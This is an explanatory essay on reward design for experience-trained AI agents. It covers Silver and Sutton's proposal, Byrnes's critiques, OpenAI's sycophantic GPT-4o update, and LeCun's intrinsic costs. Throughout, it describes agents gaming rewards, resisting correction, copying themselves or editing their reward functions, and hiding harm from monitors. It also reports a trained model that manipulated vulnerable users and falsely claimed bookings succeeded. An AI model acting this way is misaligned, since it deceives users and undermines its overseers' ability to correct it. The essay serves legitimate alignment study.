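A grounded reward measures the consequences of an agent's actions. A language tutor could be rewarded according to its pupils' exam results, and an agent looking for a stronger material according to measurements of tensile strength. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. A pastry chef's prediction from the recipe that the cake will be good isn't grounded, because it judges the cake before anyone has tasted it. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, though people are part of that experience.

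One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through RL by working with a formal proving system.

A proof checker returns an immediate, indisputable result. Most of the signals that Silver and Sutton suggest for everyday use, such as profit, likes, exam results and hunger, are less clear-cut. An exam may come months after the lesson and cover only part of what a tutor should teach. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL agents succeeded at closed problems with precise rewards but never progressed to open-ended problems where many ill-defined rewards matter at once. Much of their proposal is about how agents could learn to handle such problems.

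### A reward function that adapts to the user

Silver and Sutton think a single signal, pursued very effectively in a complex world, might be enough to produce broad intelligence. But an agent trained only to raise step counts would be little use to someone learning Spanish. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest using a neural network as the reward function, which would take in a record of the agent's interactions with the user and the world and return a single number. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and steps. If she asked for help with Spanish, it might return her exam results.

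The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation, in which one process adjusts the reward function to please users while another trains the agent on that reward. They explain it in words, but one way to write the lower level is

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_\theta(x_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, which is a way of choosing actions, $x_t$ is everything the reward network receives at time $t$, and $r_\theta(x_t)$ is the reward it returns. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, such as how much an hour of sleep counts. For any given $\theta$, the formula picks out the policy that earns the most reward. The upper level then chooses $\theta$:

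$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F \mid \pi_\theta\right]$$

where $F$ is the user's reported satisfaction. The upper optimisation contains the lower one, because how satisfied the user will be with a given $\theta$ depends on how an agent trained on it behaves. In practice neither would run to completion. The agent would train for a while, the user would report, the network would change a little, and the agent would train again.

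A fitness tracker takes readings all day, but the user might report only once a week, so a small amount of human feedback can direct a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that one can also treat human feedback as the agent's single overall reward, and the network's output as a means of earning it. On that reading, the whole system maximises reported satisfaction, which is not quite the same as fitness.

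### Two rounds of correction

The fitness example can show how correction would work. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the reward is

$$R = \text{steps} + w \times \text{sleep} + \text{fall in resting heart rate}$$

with steps in thousands a day, sleep in hours a night and the fall in heart rate in beats per minute. The weight $w$ starts at 1, and the agent can recommend one of three plans.

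| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Fall in heart rate | $R$ at $w=1$ | $R$ at $w=8$ | $R$ at $w=5$ | User's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-evening runs | 16 | 6 | 4 | **26** | 68 | 50 | 3 |
| Long lie-ins | 4 | 9 | 0 | 13 | **76** | 49 | 5 |
| Morning walks | 11 | 7.5 | 4 | 22.5 | 75 | **52.5** | 8 |

With $w$ at 1, the agent gets the most reward by recommending late-evening runs. The user follows the advice, sleeps badly and rates the agent 3 out of 10. In the first round of correction, the network raises $w$ to 8, which is too high, and the agent now gets the most reward by telling the user to stay in bed. She feels rested but no fitter, and rates it 5. In the second round, the network lowers $w$ to 5, so recommending the morning walks gets the most reward, and her rating rises to 8.

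The user never had to choose a weight or design a plan, and the network did not have to be very precise, since any $w$ between about 3.3 and 7.3 selects the walks. The scheme relies mostly on users noticing problems, which people are often better at than specifying in advance what they want.

### Correcting a bad goal in time

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to intervene, so it has to be more trustworthy. It may also be harder to interpret if it moves away from human ways of thinking.

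Silver and Sutton also claim some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes society, and it could notice that it is causing people concern or distress and change its behaviour. Developers can often correct a bad reward function gradually, by trial and error. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up all of the Earth's resources on them. Silver and Sutton argue that, in their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward function long before that point. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system, and they add that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

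This kind of correction should work well when harm is slow, visible and reversible, as it is when paperclips pile up in the street. A fitness agent could do a different kind of harm by recommending slightly too much running on hard roads. The user might feel better every week and keep giving high ratings until she got a stress fracture. Her complaint would improve the advice she gets next year, but it would come too late to prevent the injury.

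Silver and Sutton also expect the physical world to slow down AI that improves itself, because a drug trial, for example, takes time however clever its designer is. But that also delays the evidence needed to correct the reward function. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, the reward function may go uncorrected for that long.

### Steerable behaviour and stable character

Silver and Sutton do not discuss character, so they leave open whether their scheme could also produce a stable one. Their stated aim is an AI "that can be steered reliably towards arbitrary user-desired behaviours", and an agent could meet that aim without having any values of its own.

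Suppose Ana and Ben both ask an assistant about the novels they are writing. Ana is pleased by frank criticism, and Ben by praise. The reward network learns this, and the agent becomes frank with Ana and flatters Ben. Its honesty depends on who is asking, so it has no disposition to be honest. Its disposition to give people what they will approve of is fairly stable, and would let an observer predict a good deal of its behavior. But the same disposition would lead it to help a third user deceive his insurance company if he wanted to.

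The scheme could produce honesty if nearly all users rewarded honesty. Most people resent lies they discover, so an agent would often lose reward by lying. That gives it a reason to avoid lies that people would discover, much as the warehouse robot learned to avoid the parts of the walkway the camera covered.

Designers could instead put a fixed term for honesty in the reward network and prevent users from changing it. The proposal doesn't rule this out. But the agent's stable character would then depend on that term, and somebody would have to choose it, as they would with a constitution. The term would also be hard to ground in measurements, because a successful lie may not show up in any of them.

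Silver and Sutton's broader case for experience does not easily extend to values. They worry that an agent trained on human thought will inherit human mistakes, and note that one trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. Experiments can correct mistakes about physics, but it is much less clear what measurement would change if an agent wrongly concluded that promises do not matter.

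An agent under this scheme would also constantly face two of the three tests of stable character. Every correction is a round of further training, which might alter traits that nobody complained about. And whenever a user is happier with a lie than with the truth, the reward for satisfying the user opposes any honesty the agent has learned.

### When the feedback comes from a community

A user's satisfaction doesn't measure how an agent affects other people. Pupils may love an AI tutor that writes their essays, but their teachers and future employers will not. Silver and Sutton write of "human concern" and don't limit it to the user's, so a community could supply the feedback in their scheme.

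Community feedback would help keep an agent's character stable. One pupil may want something different every week, but a school's disapproval of cheating changes slowly. If almost everybody in a community rewards a trait, the agent will earn reward for it whoever it works for. Community feedback could also include public sanctions, from which agents in some simulated worlds have learned norms.

Somebody has to decide whose reports count. The people an agent affects most may be unable to report, like small children, or may not know that they have anything to report, like a job applicant whose letter an agent discarded. The developer also has to choose how to combine the reports, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose 100 pupils rate a tutor from 1 to 10. When it teaches fast, 90 of them give it a 9, and the ten who cannot keep up give it a 1. When it teaches slowly, all of them give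 it a 7. An outsider wants to change the result by using false accounts that each give the winning style a 1 and the other a 10.

| Way of combining ratings | Fast teaching | Slow teaching | Which style wins | False accounts needed to undo this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.2 | 7 | Fast | 14 |
| Median | 9 | 7 | Fast | 80 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 7 | Slow | 1 (to force a tie) |

The median is the hardest to manipulate, but the ten struggling pupils' ratings have no effect on it. Using the lowest rating protects those pupils, but it lets one malicious person spoil the result. A developer could reduce the number of false accounts by checking identities, but the agent could still influence real people's reports, for example by telling pupils that good students give high ratings.

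Large systems also face disagreement between communities. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that, with 500 million people across every culture using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". A developer could train a separate reward network for each community, but then the agent might be blunt in one country and tell polite lies in another. That variation may be acceptable in manners, but if it extended to honesty about medical risks, honesty would no longer be a stable trait of the agent.

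### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who also doubts that a learned judge could keep an agent's character stable, replied to Silver and Sutton in April 2025 in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will learn mainly by RL, but strongly disagrees that their plan would make it safe.

He begins with ways an agent could game the signals. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes sleep, it could drug the user. An agent with enough power could force her to exercise and stop her from turning it off. The fitness table shows why changing the weight on sleep would not fix the paint shaker problem. Suppose the shaker records 60,000 steps a day while the user sleeps 7.5 hours and her heart rate stays the same. That plan scores 67.5, 120 and 97.5 at the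 three settings of $w$, higher than every honest plan at each setting. The network could stop counting steps, but with $w$ at 5 the long lie-ins would then score higher than the walks.

Silver and Sutton would presumably answer that the user would see the paint shaker and complain. Byrnes replies that her complaint is also a signal, so an agent could get more reward by forcing her to give good feedback or by finding a flaw in how the system measures it. Silver and Sutton's agent would be well equipped to do this because, they suggest, it could learn to predict the effects of its actions, including its future dialogue with the user. An agent that can foresee a complaint can prevent it by fixing the problem or by persuading the user that there isn't one.

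Byrnes then considers the bi-level scheme itself, though he is not certain he has understood it. He pictures a network that can choose among reward functions by putting different weights on 100 signals, a set of options he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that if every one of those reward functions would make a powerful agent dangerous, a sophisticated way of choosing among them does not help.

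This does not follow simply from the dangers of each signal alone. Steps and sleep together make a better reward than either does separately, because evening runs reduce sleep and lie-ins reduce steps. Byrnes offers to find a way to game any reward function that somebody writes down, but his offer doesn't prove that every reward function can be gamed. For tampering, though, his conclusion is hard to avoid. The network's output depends only on the readings and reports it receives, so an agent that controls all of them can produce whatever combination scores highest, regardless of the weights. To prevent this, designers would need at least some signals that the agent cannot control, and there will be fewer of those as agents become more capable.

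Much therefore depends on how capable the agent is, since a phone app cannot force anybody to run. Byrnes accepts that training an agent, seeing what it does wrong and changing the reward works well today, and he expects it to keep working for a while. He even expected this approach to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without any new ideas. But he thinks it will eventually fail, because a good enough planner will plan around correction, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

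An agent might resist correction because it chooses plans with its value function, which may disagree with the reward function. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though the drug would feel good. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Similarly, an agent that has learned to value high step counts could foresee that a complaint from the user will lead to fewer steps. If it can plan months ahead, it has a reason to prevent the complaint. The reward function could penalise this afterwards, but that would be too late if the agent had already copied itself elsewhere or edited the reward function.

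Rewarding the agent only for short-term results would make such plans less likely. Byrnes agrees that this might help, and mentions that other researchers at DeepMind have studied one such method, MONA. But long-term planning is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal, and Byrnes shares their view that very capable AI will probably need it.

Byrnes claims that an agent of this kind would be indifferent to people and treat them well only when it gained by doing so, even if it understood them perfectly. An agent that sees a man queueing for ice cream might learn what he wants and how queueing gets it, but this does not give the agent any desire to wait its turn. Byrnes thinks most people have such desires because of drives built into the brain's reward function, and he wants to find out how to give an agent something similar.

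### What Sutton and Silver have said since

Sutton replied on X by 25 April, and Byrnes responded in a thread there. In his talks, Sutton has questioned whether people should worry at all. In one that Byrnes quotes, Sutton points out that the AIs people fear do not exist yet, and asks whether the threat comes from them or from people's suspicion of anything unfamiliar. In September 2025 he told a conference in Shanghai that "fear of AI is exaggerated" and that certain organisations and people who benefit from it are stoking it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Sutton does not explain in any of these remarks how to stop an agent from gaming its reward.

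Sutton and Byrnes may also want different things. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event where Sutton argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. If people do that, their feedback can keep an agent's character stable only until then, so the disposition the agent has acquired by that time will matter even more.

Silver has been more willing to discuss the danger. In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, he suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change course as soon as its paperclip-making began to distress people. He said that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes replies that nobody has explained how to write "human well-being" as a reward function, and that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress might simply suppress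 the signs.

The proposal is still influential at Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, where Huang and Lin say the Era of Experience is the "north star". Silver's main public statement about safety at the company is the plan he described to Wired in April 2026 to watch agents in simulations. It does not mention users correcting the reward. None of the roles Kahn lists for the six cofounders hired in September concerns safety, although other staff may work on it. One of the six, Wojciech Czarnecki, has studied how agents learn to cooperate and compete, which could help the company find out how its agents treat each other.

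### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI has tried using feedback from ordinary users as a reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

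OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automatic evaluations looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The episode gives Silver and Sutton some support, because OpenAI corrected the model quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. But the correction depended on staff who interpreted the feedback and were willing to overrule the ratings. A strict bi-level scheme would have counted a higher average rating as success, and the test on users suggests that it might well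 have kept the flattering model.

The ratings were also not much like the reports Silver and Sutton have in mind. People who press thumbs-up on advice usually haven't followed it yet, so their rating is closer to prejudgement than to a report of how well the advice worked. In its original announcement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's community forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ratings collected a month later might have been less favourable to flattery. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from this case how much of the problem came from the ratings.

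### Manipulation learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of user feedback more clearly. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

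Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations that resembled therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and received an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

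Not all users reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of simulated users. Most gave sensible feedback, and only 2 per cent would reward the model for encouraging them to do harmful things. The model learned to identify that 2 per cent from the information it had about them and to manipulate them, while it behaved well with everyone else. This is close to the opposite of a stable character, because someone could watch dozens of good conversations and still be badly wrong about how the model would treat the next user.

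Standard tests did not reveal the change. In the mixed population, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

Two remedies were only partly effective. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but the harmful behaviour declined little even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. They also used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training, and in one version gave it a constitution to apply. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the trained model stopped lying about tickets and began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter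 was worse at detecting this kind of harm.

Williams and colleagues say that their simulated users sometimes behaved unrealistically. They also trained only on conversations of one or two exchanges, because attempts with up to ten were unstable. But they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also warn that users could, deliberately or by accident, train a model through their feedback to behave harmfully only when it recognises their profile. A community that corrects an agent through ratings might miss such behaviour, because other members would never see it.

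All of these models were trained on human text and started out fairly well behaved. An agent trained without text would not start out that way, though it would also have to learn from scratch which people it could fool.

The experiments used ratings alone, whereas Silver and Sutton would combine them with grounded signals. Those signals could have made a real difference to the booking assistant, because the airline's records show whether a ticket exists. But users were less satisfied when the assistant told the truth, so a network adjusted to raise their satisfaction would tend to put less weight on those records. Asking for the rating after the trip would help, since a passenger without a ticket finds out at the airport. The people in the therapy conversations may never make such a discovery, and some might still be grateful to the assistant a year later.

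## Built-in social drives modelled on the brain

People learn largely from experience, as an experience-trained agent would, and most of them come to care about others and feel bad about deceiving them. A good doctor, for example, learns from how her patients react, but she will still tell a man to stop drinking when he doesn't want to hear it. Toddlers try to comfort a crying playmate years before they can read, so this care doesn't depend on reading. If the brain learns from rewards, some reward function must be able to produce care for others, because the human one usually does.

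That is the strongest case for building social drives into an agent's reward function. Steven Byrnes, who doubts both learned judges and Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards, has spent years trying to identify these drives in people. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he points out that the reward function is a tiny part of an RL agent's code but has an enormous influence on what the agent does. Swapping the plus and minus signs in AlphaZero's reward, for example, would make it superhuman at losing. Yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page RL textbook spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He finds the same imbalance among neuroscientists interested in AI, who mostly study how the brain learns from rewards and pay little attention to what triggers those rewards.

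### The brain as a learner with innate rewards

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts from random connections and learns during a person's life. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify in some detail. It supplies innate rewards, such as the unpleasantness of pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, though Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define the term.

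One small group of neurons in the hypothalamus makes an animal feel hungry, makes food more rewarding and reduces the animal's sensitivity to pain. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes expects similar small circuits to underlie drives such as the wish to be liked. He also argues that rodent studies have clearly established that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can coordinate innate social reactions.

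In this account, a reward is a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese causes rewards in the brain of a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. Desires are learned. A person comes to want whatever they were thinking about just before a reward arrived, whether that was a nap or world peace. If the thought stops predicting reward, the desire soon fades.

This makes lasting kindness hard to explain. Suppose a child learns to be kind because adults praise her. She will also have many chances to be unkind without any adult finding out, and experience should teach her to take them. For kindness to last, being unkind has to feel bad even when nobody else knows.

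### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces four kinds of reward. The kind depends on whether the observer's brain treats another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about the observer.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
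|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval: it feels good when they like or admire the observer |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

Sympathy is fairly simple. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, so people want to relieve the suffering. This unpleasant feeling is stronger when the other person seems important, because the observer's own bodily arousal multiplies it.

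In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes describes someone talking to a woman, Zoe. If Zoe is paying attention to them and seems pleased, that feels good, so they want her to like what they are doing. Later they can get a weaker version of the same reward by imagining what she would think. Byrnes believes that this weaker reward is what pride is, and that people get it perhaps 10,000 times a day, often without noticing.

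Pride could explain how people stick to plans that take years to bring a benefit. Byrnes argues that saving for a car is already pleasant, because the saver imagines his friends' admiration each time he puts money aside. Pride could also make people honest when nobody is watching. Someone who admires honest people can feel good about returning a lost wallet before anyone hears of it.

Approval also affects which desires people are glad to have. Many people want sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they liked it. Byrnes thinks people mostly endorse the desires that would impress the people they admire. An ordinary RL agent would lack this reason to reject its own desires. If it wants something, it will usually want to keep wanting it, because that makes the agent more likely to get it.

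Byrnes thinks that if designers tried to produce pride by secretly pressing a reward button whenever they saw a robot follow a rule, the robot would instead learn to want people to notice it following rules, which is a much less useful desire.

### Why punishing harm can teach an agent to hide it

The button depends on what the robot visibly does. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. A plainer name is behaviour-based. Rewards based on a judge's scores for an assistant's answers, exam results or users' complaints are all behaviour-based. A thought-based reward also depends on what happens inside the agent, such as what it expects or intends.

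In an invented example, a robot helps Walter, an old man, out of bed every morning. A rough lift hurts him but saves time, which earns the robot 2 extra points. The designers deduct 10 points whenever Walter complains of pain. He complains about nine rough lifts in ten, so each one loses the robot an average of 9 points, and it learns to be gentle. Then Walter has a stroke and can no longer speak, and he manages to signal his pain after only one rough lift in 20.

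The designers could instead deduct the 10 points whenever the robot itself predicts that a lift will hurt Walter. It probably learned to predict his pain, because doing so was a good way to predict his complaints. Suppose a device that reads the robot's internal activity detects this prediction nine times in ten.

| What triggers the penalty | Walter's condition | How often it triggers | Average result of a rough lift |
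|---|---|---|---|
| Walter complains | Can speak | 90% | 2 − 9 = −7 |
| Walter complains | Cannot speak | 5% | 2 − 0.5 = +1.5 |
| The robot expects to hurt him | Can speak | 90% | 2 − 9 = −7 |
| The robot expects to hurt him | Cannot speak | 90% | 2 − 9 = −7 |

The penalty for complaints teaches the robot to avoid hurting Walter when he can complain, but the penalty for expecting to hurt him might teach it to avoid hurting him even when he can't. The robot could also receive this second penalty while it is still considering a plan, which would be especially useful if the plan were irreversible.

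An agent won't necessarily learn the rule that earns the most reward. Redwood Research explains in a post on how training selects an AI's motivations that quite different motivations can produce behaviour that RL rewards equally well, so the robot might still be gentle because it cares about Walter. But Byrnes argues that as training continues, the agent will sooner or later break a rule unnoticed and get rewarded for it. "Never hurt anyone" is simpler than a rule with an exception, but that would not stop the agent from learning the exception. DeepMind's MuZero can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, so a more capable agent could surely learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will find out.

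Designers might try to prevent this by setting up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punishing the agent each time it takes one. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have punished for several escape attempts. One day there is a riot, the guards are dead, the front door is open and a bus is waiting outside. Nobody would expect the prisoner to stay in his cell, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but he still wants to get out.

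A commenter on the post objects that monitoring only has to be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit its mistakes, and that Byrnes seems to assume a hostile AI with perfect abilities and helpful AIs with obvious flaws. This is a good objection to Byrnes calling behaviour-based rewards "doomed". Byrnes replies with the narrower claim that the agent would like to escape if it were sure of getting away with it, whether or not it ever gets the chance. In that case, good monitoring may be enough for safety, but the agent's good behaviour would depend on the monitoring, so it wouldn't be evidence of good character.

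### How a brain could read its own thoughts

A thought-based reward needs a reliable way to recognise the relevant thought. This is difficult because an agent learns its concepts, and nobody knows in advance where in the network they will end up. Evolution had the same problem, because genes can build a detector for the sight of a face but can't specify which neurons in the cortex will represent the idea of an absent friend in trouble.

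In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses spiders as a simpler example. The genes can specify a circuit that reacts to a big spider in plain view, but not one that reacts to the knowledge that a spider is under the bed. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, a person could stop the unpleasant feeling by closing their eyes.

He proposes that the brain contains a predictor that takes thoughts as its input and helps to determine the reward. For sympathy, the predictor learns from meetings with real people. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and the predictor learns which thoughts go with them. When no person is present, the predictor stops learning but still affects the reward. One simplified way to write this is

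$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, h\,\bigl(y - f_w(z)\bigr)\,\nabla_w f_w(z)$$

where $z$ is the current pattern of thoughts and $f_w(z)$ is the predictor's estimate of how much another person is suffering. The innate circuits' own reading of that person's distress is $y$. The adjustable numbers in the predictor are $w$, $\eta$ sets how fast they change, and $\nabla_w f_w(z)$ gives the direction of change that would raise the estimate. The switch $h$ is 1 when the innate detectors register a person and 0 when they don't. If a friend is abroad, $h$ is 0 and the predictor doesn't change, but thinking of her in pain still produces a high $f_w(z)$, which the brain turns into an unpleasant reward.

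Without the switch, the predictor would learn from every occasion when someone thought about an absent friend and no real distress was in view, and it would eventually stop responding to such thoughts. The switch prevents this, so the reward continues and the value function isn't trained to unlearn the desire to help.

Byrnes tests the idea on himself in *Reward Function Design* (2025). He imagines a supernatural being offering to buy his wife a small bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a distant planet of happy, peaceful aliens, and nobody would ever know. He would refuse because thinking about their suffering would immediately be unpleasant, even though he has never met an alien and these ones have no faces. An agent with a behaviour-based reward would get no such signal, so a long series of increasingly cruel offers could gradually teach it to accept. Byrnes introduces the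 post by saying "I don't have all the answers" and warns that his account of the brain is oversimplified.

### How an agent could defeat the reading

A commenter asked Byrnes why his argument against behaviour-based rewards wouldn't also apply to any imperfect thought-based reward. An agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it could learn to deceive an outside observer. Reading thoughts gives the designers better information, but as with the warehouse judge, the agent can still gain by faking if the reading fails often enough.

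Walter's robot might learn to avoid thinking about harming him, rather than to avoid harming him, by planning its lifts only in terms of angles and seconds. If the device then recognised the expected harm only one time in ten, a rough lift would still earn an average of 2 − 1 = 1 point.

People also avoid the discomfort of sympathy, and Byrnes lists several ways they do it. They can look away, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, or decide that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, or actually doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He thinks they do so partly for approval, since it feels good to imagine others seeing them as compassionate. Anxiety can also force people to attend to things they would rather ignore, and love and a general interest in other people may help. If this is right, sympathy alone would do a poor job of keeping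 an agent's character stable, because it depends on several other drives to keep it working.

A stronger penalty might make things worse. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes compares another person's distress to rubbish in a park. Someone bothered by one piece of litter may pick it up, but someone who finds a dumpster's worth will probably go to another part of the park. A robot that lost 100 points for each thought of Walter's pain would have even more reason to stop thinking about Walter.

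A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* argues that an agent has reason to keep knowledge that sometimes triggers a penalty if it also earns reward in other ways. For example, a robot that never represents Walter's pain can't tell when he needs his medicine. But it might learn to use the concept of his pain when giving medicine and avoid it when lifting, so this protection works best when the same thought is useful for both.

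Byrnes partly agreed with the commenter's objection. He noted that curiosity, which also rewards something inside the agent, does not make an agent safe and in his view makes the problem harder. He lists as the main weakness of his essay on behaviour-based rewards that it doesn't explain in detail why human social drives escape its argument. He has since given a partial answer, the predictor that learns only in the presence of real people. This explains why sympathy doesn't fade by itself, but it doesn't show that sympathy would survive in an agent that trained very hard to get around it.

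Researchers can already find some meaningful features inside trained networks, such as the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. But a reward based on such a feature would push the network to do the same things without activating it. In an agent trained without human text, designers would also have to find the right features and recheck them whenever the agent learned new concepts.

### LeCun's intrinsic costs and artificial empathy

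Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a simpler way to give an agent drives. The agent has an "intrinsic cost" module that measures its discomfort at each moment. Designers write this module, and learning cannot change it. A separate critic learns to predict future discomfort, much as a value function predicts future reward, and the agent plans actions to reduce the predicted discomfort. LeCun suggests that the module could reduce the agent's discomfort when it perceives joy in nearby people, to encourage empathy.

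Fixing the cost in advance would give the agent at least one stable component, whatever else it learned. Users couldn't talk the agent out of its drives, and later training couldn't erode them.

But a drive can be wrong even if the agent cannot change it. Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis of intrinsic costs "cursory and flawed", though he credits LeCun with having a proposal, which he says most researchers in the field lack. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that RL and planning algorithms turn harmless-sounding objectives into ruthless ones. An agent given the objective "It's good if the human is happy" would look for whatever makes happiness most likely, which could include drugging the human. If the module detects joy from smiles, making people smile would be even easier. The agent could do either without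 editing the module.

In LeCun's design, the agent chooses plans using the critic's predictions of future cost, and the critic can misjudge an unfamiliar plan. Making the cost function unchangeable therefore does not guarantee that the agent's motives stay the same.

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has gone further towards building empathy into working agents, by modelling them on brain circuits for sharing emotions. When one agent sees another in distress, it enters a similar state, and relieving the other's distress becomes rewarding. In simple simulated situations, these agents help others even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. This is evidence that an empathy-like reward can produce helping without human text. But in a simple world, distress is easy to recognise and there are few ways to fake or avoid the signal. Other researchers have given simulated agents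 rewards for fairness or for influencing each other, and it is similarly unclear how far those results extend.

### What the human evidence shows

Some evidence suggests that care for others starts early and isn't only a wish for credit. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which infants' pupils shrank both when they helped someone and when they watched someone else help. If the infants had cared only about being the helper, watching should not have had the same effect. The researchers inferred that infants find the relief of suffering rewarding in itself. That fits a sympathy reward, though pupil size is an indirect measure of what an infant feels.

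Psychopathy suggests that understanding people is not enough to make someone care about them. Byrnes and many popular writers call people with this kind of callousness "sociopaths". Clearer Thinking compares their view of other people to that of a Grand Theft Auto player, who may throw a stranger out of a car to get across town faster. Many such people grow up among ordinary norms and know well what other people want. Byrnes thinks their sympathy and approval rewards are very weak. He links one type of sociopathy to low bodily arousal, which would directly reduce sympathy if arousal multiplies it.

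If Byrnes is right, an agent could learn all about human feelings and receive plenty of correction from a community, and still not care. That would be a serious problem for proposals that rely on feedback alone. But Byrnes describes his views on these conditions as speculative, and people can be callous for different reasons. One reader told him they were overwhelmed by other people's suffering as a child but felt little of it as an adult. Byrnes found it plausible that the reader had learned to suppress the feeling because it was so unpleasant. In that case, the drive may have been strong at first, and experience may have largely disabled it.

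It is also easy to read too much into the evidence on upbringing. Byrnes generally prefers to explain personality differences among adults from the same culture by differences in the strength of their innate drives. He relies mainly on heritability research, which measures how much of the variation among people goes with differences in their genes. But nearly everyone in such research had a human body, learned a language and grew up with people who looked after them. If they all had enough of what a child needs, upbringing could explain little of the variation and still be essential. These studies don't cover an agent that never had a childhood.

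Upbringing also clearly affects what people approve of. In Byrnes's example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels proud to wear them, and might mock a stranger in skinny ones. An approval drive makes people adopt the norms of those they admire, but it doesn't itself contain a norm against skinny jeans or lying. Designers who gave an agent this drive would still need to place the agent in a society with good norms and make sure it admired the right people there.

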